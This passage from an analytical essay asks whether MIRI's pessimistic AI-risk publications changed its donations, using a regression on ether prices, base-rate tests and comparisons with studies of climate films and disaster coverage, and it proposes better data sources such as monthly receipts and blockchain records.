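| A few large gifts | Jumps the size of one or two gifts, with the rest fairly steady | Depends on those donors' plans | A handful of people and foundations |

The best evidence for the alarm explanation would be a sudden increase in small gifts from first-time donors soon after a publication, while the price of ether was falling, because neither rival explanation predicts that.

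Yearly totals can't show such a burst, and they can move in the opposite direction to the number of donors. MIRI's 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors, slightly less than the summer 2015 fundraiser described by Soares (2015), which had 263 donors. But its contributions for the whole year rose 44%, mostly because of Open Philanthropy's first grant.

### A simple regression

A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. A simple one for MIRI is:

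ln(Cₜ) = a + b × ln(Pₜ) + c × Aₜ + d × Fₜ + eₜ

- Cₜ is contributions in year t, and ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms make the regression compare percentage changes, so 2021 has less influence than it would in dollars.
- Pₜ is the average price of ether that year.
- Aₜ marks the years after a pessimistic publication. It is 1 from 2022 on and 0 before.
- Fₜ is 1 if MIRI ran a formal fundraiser that year and 0 if it didn't.
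- a is the starting level, and b, c and d measure the effects of price, publications and fundraisers.
- eₜ is the part of the year's result that the other terms miss.

Least squares, the usual method, finds the values of a, b, c and d that minimize the sum of the squared errors. If b were 1, contributions would double whenever the ether price doubled.

Ether has traded only since August 2015, which leaves ten full years. The prices are from MetalCharts' *Ethereum Price History*:

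| Year | Average ether price | Aₜ | Fₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $9.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | $222 | 0 | 1 |
| 2018 | $481 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | $181 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | $308 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | $2,779 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | $1,982 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | $1,795 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | $3,048 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | $3,066 | 1 | 1 |

With MIRI's contributions for these years, b is 0.39, c is −2.52 and d is −0.01. The first row below converts b and c into percentages, with 95% ranges in brackets. The other rows change one thing at a time.

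| Version | Effect of a doubling in the ether price | Effect of the publication marker |
|---|---|---|
| All ten years, booked series | +31% (+4% to +65%) | −92% (−97% to −77%) |
| Without 2021 | +21% (−8% to +58%) | −86% (−97% to −44%) |
| Spendable series | +24% (+9% to +42%) | −60% (−79% to −25%) |
| Without the three largest donors | +6% (−14% to +31%) | −43% (−79% to +51%) |
| Marker only in 2022, 2023 and 2025 | +8% (−33% to +76%) | −69% (−97% to +192%) |

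It would be a serious mistake to conclude from the first row alone that pessimism caused a statistically significant 92% drop in MIRI's donations.

### Why the regression can't settle the matter

The publication marker measures everything that changed at MIRI after 2021. By then MIRI had $29.6 million in savings and was giving up most of its research, and Open Philanthropy's large grants had ended. If Yudkowsky had written nothing in 2022, a marker for "2022 and later" would still have a large negative coefficient.

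MIRI held no fundraiser in 2022, 2023 or 2024, which limits how much the fundraiser marker can help. The only year with both a fundraiser and an earlier pessimistic publication is 2025. To separate the effect of fundraisers from that of pessimistic publications, the regression has to rely on 2020 and 2021, when MIRI also had no fundraiser but received more than in any other year.

The regression therefore estimates a fundraiser effect of −1%, with a range from −61% to +156%. This estimate is hard to believe, since the December fundraiser supplied most of MIRI's 2025 contributions. The regression assumes that fundraisers affect donations and not the reverse, but MIRI (2025) explains that it didn't need to run a fundraiser for years because of the generous support it received in 2020 and 2021.

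The apparent effect of ether's price also depends on 2021, when MIRI received 45% of the ten-year total. Without 2021, the range for the price effect includes zero. If 2016, when ether averaged less than $10, is also excluded, a doubling in price is associated with a rise of only about 1%.

The spendable series counts the 2021 MKR gift in the years when MIRI could spend it. That change alone reduces the publications' apparent damage from 92% to 60%, with no difference in donors' behavior.

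The regression has no term for the large-gift explanation, so the fourth row tests it indirectly by removing donations from Open Philanthropy, Buterin and the MKR donor. This assumes, as before, that MIRI booked Open Philanthropy's grants in equal yearly parts. Both effects are then too small to distinguish from zero. This is decent evidence that a few donors produced most of the pattern in the first row, though it can't show why they gave.

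Even the 95% ranges are too narrow. They assume that each year's error is independent of the last, but a donor who gives $16 million in one year makes a fundraiser less likely in the next. The regression estimates four numbers from only ten years of data, which leaves little data to correct for this. Even under the regression's assumptions, publications would have to nearly triple contributions, or cut them by about two thirds, and keep them there for years before the effect could be distinguished from random variation.

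### How surprising were the falls of 2022 and 2023?

A simpler test uses only the direction of each change. Contributions fell in seven of the 15 year-on-year comparisons from 2010 to 2025: 2011, 2014, 2018, 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

If someone picks two of the 15 at random, the chance that both are falls is 20%. There are 15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105 possible pairs, and 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 of them contain two falls.

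The falls in 2022 and 2023 are weak evidence even against the claim that publications raise donations. Two years with no connection to MIRI's publications would look as bad for that claim one time in five. The evidence is weaker still because donations were almost certain to fall in 2022 after the record gifts of 2021.

Adding 2025, the year of the book, gives two falls and a rise. Three years picked at random would include at least two falls 45% of the time. No result from three years could have been convincing, because three rises would happen by chance 12% of the time and three falls 8%, and researchers usually want a figure below 5%.

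The alternative series don't make this test work. If we leave out 2021 and compare 2022 with 2020, seven of the 14 changes are falls, and the 20% becomes 23%. In the spendable series, the directions stay the same, but the fall in 2022 shrinks from 94% to 66% and the fall in 2023 from 25% to 10%. Without the three largest donors, the fall in 2022 becomes a small rise.

### What happens within a year

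The two 2022 essays came out 90 and 155 days into the year, and the op-ed came out 87 days into 2023. The book came out after 258 days of 2025 had passed, which left less time for it to affect the yearly total. If MIRI's donations arrived evenly and the book doubled them from its release date, the 2025 total would rise by only 29%. In practice, most of that year's money came in December, so the total reflects the period after the book's release more than it would if donations were even, but it still can't be used to separate the book's effect from the fundraiser's.

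Yearly average prices omit just as much detail. Ether's average price was more than twice as high in 2018 as in 2017, so the regression treats 2018 as the better year for cryptocurrency donors, even though the price peaked that January and fell for most of the year. The averages for 2024 and 2025 are also above the 2021 average, although MIRI's cryptocurrency donors gave far more in 2021. When Buterin donated in May 2021, ether was worth about $4,170 a coin, 50% above that year's average.

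Monthly ether prices show which publications would make good tests if MIRI's monthly receipts were public. According to *Ethereum Price*, ether cost $3,450 on April 1, 2022, the day of the first essay, and $1,060 on July 1, so any boost from the essays would have coincided with a 69% fall in the price. Ether was above $4,300 when the book came out and had fallen to $2,800 by December 1, when the fundraiser began.

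The op-ed's effect is the easiest of the four to isolate, because ether cost between $1,628 and $1,925 on the first of every month from April to October 2023 and MIRI wasn't running a fundraiser. Monthly income figures for 2023 might be more useful than all 16 yearly totals.

### Choosing events after seeing the money

A critic who knows the yearly figures could make a damning chart by matching three publications to rises in contributions. Contributions rose 157% in 2017, when the "fire alarm" essay came out; 238% in 2021, after the gloomy research update of December 2020; and 284% in 2025, when the book came out.

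A defender could draw the opposite chart using only 2022 and 2023. Both charts would be accurate but almost useless as evidence, because either side could choose its events after seeing the results. Three years picked at random from the series will include at least one rise 92% of the time, so a critic with three candidate warnings can almost always match one with a rise.

Analysts have the same freedom in choosing the time window. The last row of the regression table uses the same money and publications but marks only the years in which a publication came out, and the range then runs from a 97% loss to almost a tripling.

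An analyst can avoid this problem by writing down the events, the window and the measure before looking at the figures. That is no longer possible for MIRI's 2026 total, because the $12.9 million from two donors is already public. But an analyst could still record a prediction about something MIRI hasn't reported, such as the number of first gifts under $1,000 in each month after the book.

### What have studies of other causes found?

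*An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, is probably the closest parallel to MIRI's publications, because it warned a wide audience about a global danger. *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) tested whether the film led people to buy voluntary carbon offsets, which fund projects that reduce emissions. Carbonfund, a nonprofit that sold offsets, provided records of 12,902 purchases with dates and postcodes. Jacobsen compared purchases in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with those in areas further away.

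Purchases in the nearby areas rose by about 50% relative to the others during the film's first two months. The effect was weaker in the third and fourth months and close to zero by the fifth. A year later, when the original offsets expired, there was little sign that the same people bought more.

This result supports part of the critics' case. The film's list of suggested actions didn't include buying offsets, so alarm raised money without a direct appeal. But the sums were small. Jacobsen estimates that the film led to about 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund, worth $16,150 in total.

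A similar effect would be too small to detect in MIRI's yearly accounts. If donations arrive evenly, a 50% rise for two months adds about 8% to the year's total. For a year like 2022 that is roughly $133,000, which one donor could give or withhold. MIRI's contributions typically differ from the regression's prediction by a factor of about 1.7. With that much noise and a publication in half of all years, an analyst would need more than 600 years of accounts to detect an 8% effect.

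Donors can also respond within a day. Brown and Minty (2006), in *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami*, asked roughly three dozen US charities for their daily online donations after the Indian Ocean tsunami, and eight agreed. Coverage peaked on December 30 and donations peaked on December 31, but that was also the tax deadline. Donations spiked again on January 31, the last day of a special extension.

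Brown and Minty estimated that one more minute of evening television news about the 2004 tsunami raised that day's donations by about 13%. Events in the disaster might have driven both coverage and donations, so they also looked at days when Iraq war news displaced tsunami coverage, and the estimate barely changed. In the later journal version, Brown's *Media coverage and charitable giving after the 2004 tsunami*, a similar correction reduced the estimate to about 2.5%. Even with daily data on a heavily covered disaster, the estimated size of the effect depended greatly on the method.

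The effect also varied between charities. In the 2006 version, television coverage had no detectable effect on donations to two of the eight, and donations to one fell slightly. Publicity for a cause may therefore not increase donations to a particular organisation.

The kind of story also affects giving. Brown and Wong's *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief* examines donations after the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar. Giving was higher on days with reports of new events, while human-interest stories and stories about institutions had no discernible effect. An op-ed about a future danger isn't much like a report of a cyclone, so MIRI's readers may respond less, or more slowly, than disaster donors.

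An alarming publication probably raises a nonprofit's income by tens of percent at most, for a few months. MIRI could be an exception, because a single convinced reader might give millions of dollars. But then the increase would come from one or two large gifts, and only those donors could say what prompted them.

### Data that would do better

Monthly receipts would help most. MIRI must have them, since it could report how much it received on a single day, December 31, 2025. Outsiders can only ask MIRI for these figures, but it could publish the number and total value of gifts in each month, grouped by size, without naming donors.

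The number of gifts is more useful than their value, because a few unusually large gifts could distort the dollar total. Jacobsen mainly counted purchases for the same reason. Suppose a charity usually gets 40 gifts a month. A 50% rise for two months would bring in 120 gifts instead of the usual 80. If donors decide independently, the two-month count would typically vary by about 9 by chance, so the extra 40 would be easy to see.

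A comparison group would make the test stronger, as the distant postcodes did for Jacobsen. Other AI safety charities could serve as that group if they also shared monthly counts. A rise at MIRI alone after the op-ed would suggest that the op-ed caused it, while a rise at all the charities would suggest that the cause was general interest in AI.

The dates of donors' first gifts would show whether a publication attracted new donors. MIRI's donor database should contain these dates. For public gifts, outsiders can try Vipul Naik's Donations List Website. Rice explains in *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* that the site has a page for each pair of donor and recipient, listing all recorded gifts between them. The site covers only public or voluntarily shared donations, and Rice described its update schedule as somewhat arbitrary, so the first gift listed may not be the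 donor's first.

Saved copies of MIRI's list of top contributors also show that, between October 2025 and May 2026, the totals rose by $160,000 for Blake Borgeson, $100,000 for Richard Schwall and $75,000 for Edwin Evans. MIRI thanks all three for giving to the December fundraiser. Borgeson and Evans sat on MIRI's board, according to ProPublica, so they probably knew its views on AI without reading its bestselling book.

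These differences don't show exactly when a gift was made, and they include matching money. Jaan Tallinn's total rose by $546,000 between the same copies, which is close to the $543,000 he granted in November 2020, so MIRI may have added an old grant late.

Public blockchain records can date cryptocurrency gifts to the minute. The steps are simple:

1. Find the donation address on the charity's website or a saved copy of it.
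2. Enter the address in a block explorer, a free site that lists every transfer to it.
3. Convert each transfer to dollars at that day's price. St. Louis Fed's *Cryptocurrencies* has daily ether prices from May 2016 and bitcoin prices from December 2014.

Large gifts may be traceable by their amounts even without the charity's address, because few transfers are for exactly 3,001 MKR. But many charities use payment services that create a new address for each donor, and blockchain records can't show gifts from people who sold their coins first. The records would be most useful for 2017 and 2021, when MIRI received the most cryptocurrency.

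Fundraiser pages often have a progress bar, as the one for summer 2015 did. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many web pages, so a researcher can note the total on each date and calculate how fast money arrived. The researcher should check whether the bar includes matching funds and compare campaigns at the same stage. On December 24, 2025, MIRI had raised $514,853 before matching. At that pace it would have finished with about $665,000, but it raised $1.8 million.

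Of these sources, only donor surveys record donors' reasons for giving. MIRI could add two optional questions to its donation form, asking when the donor first heard of MIRI and what prompted the gift. Asking at the time of the gift limits memory errors, although donors may still give flattering answers. The form would also miss everyone who read the book and decided not to give, so MIRI would need to survey its newsletter readers to learn whether alarm discouraged some readers from giving.
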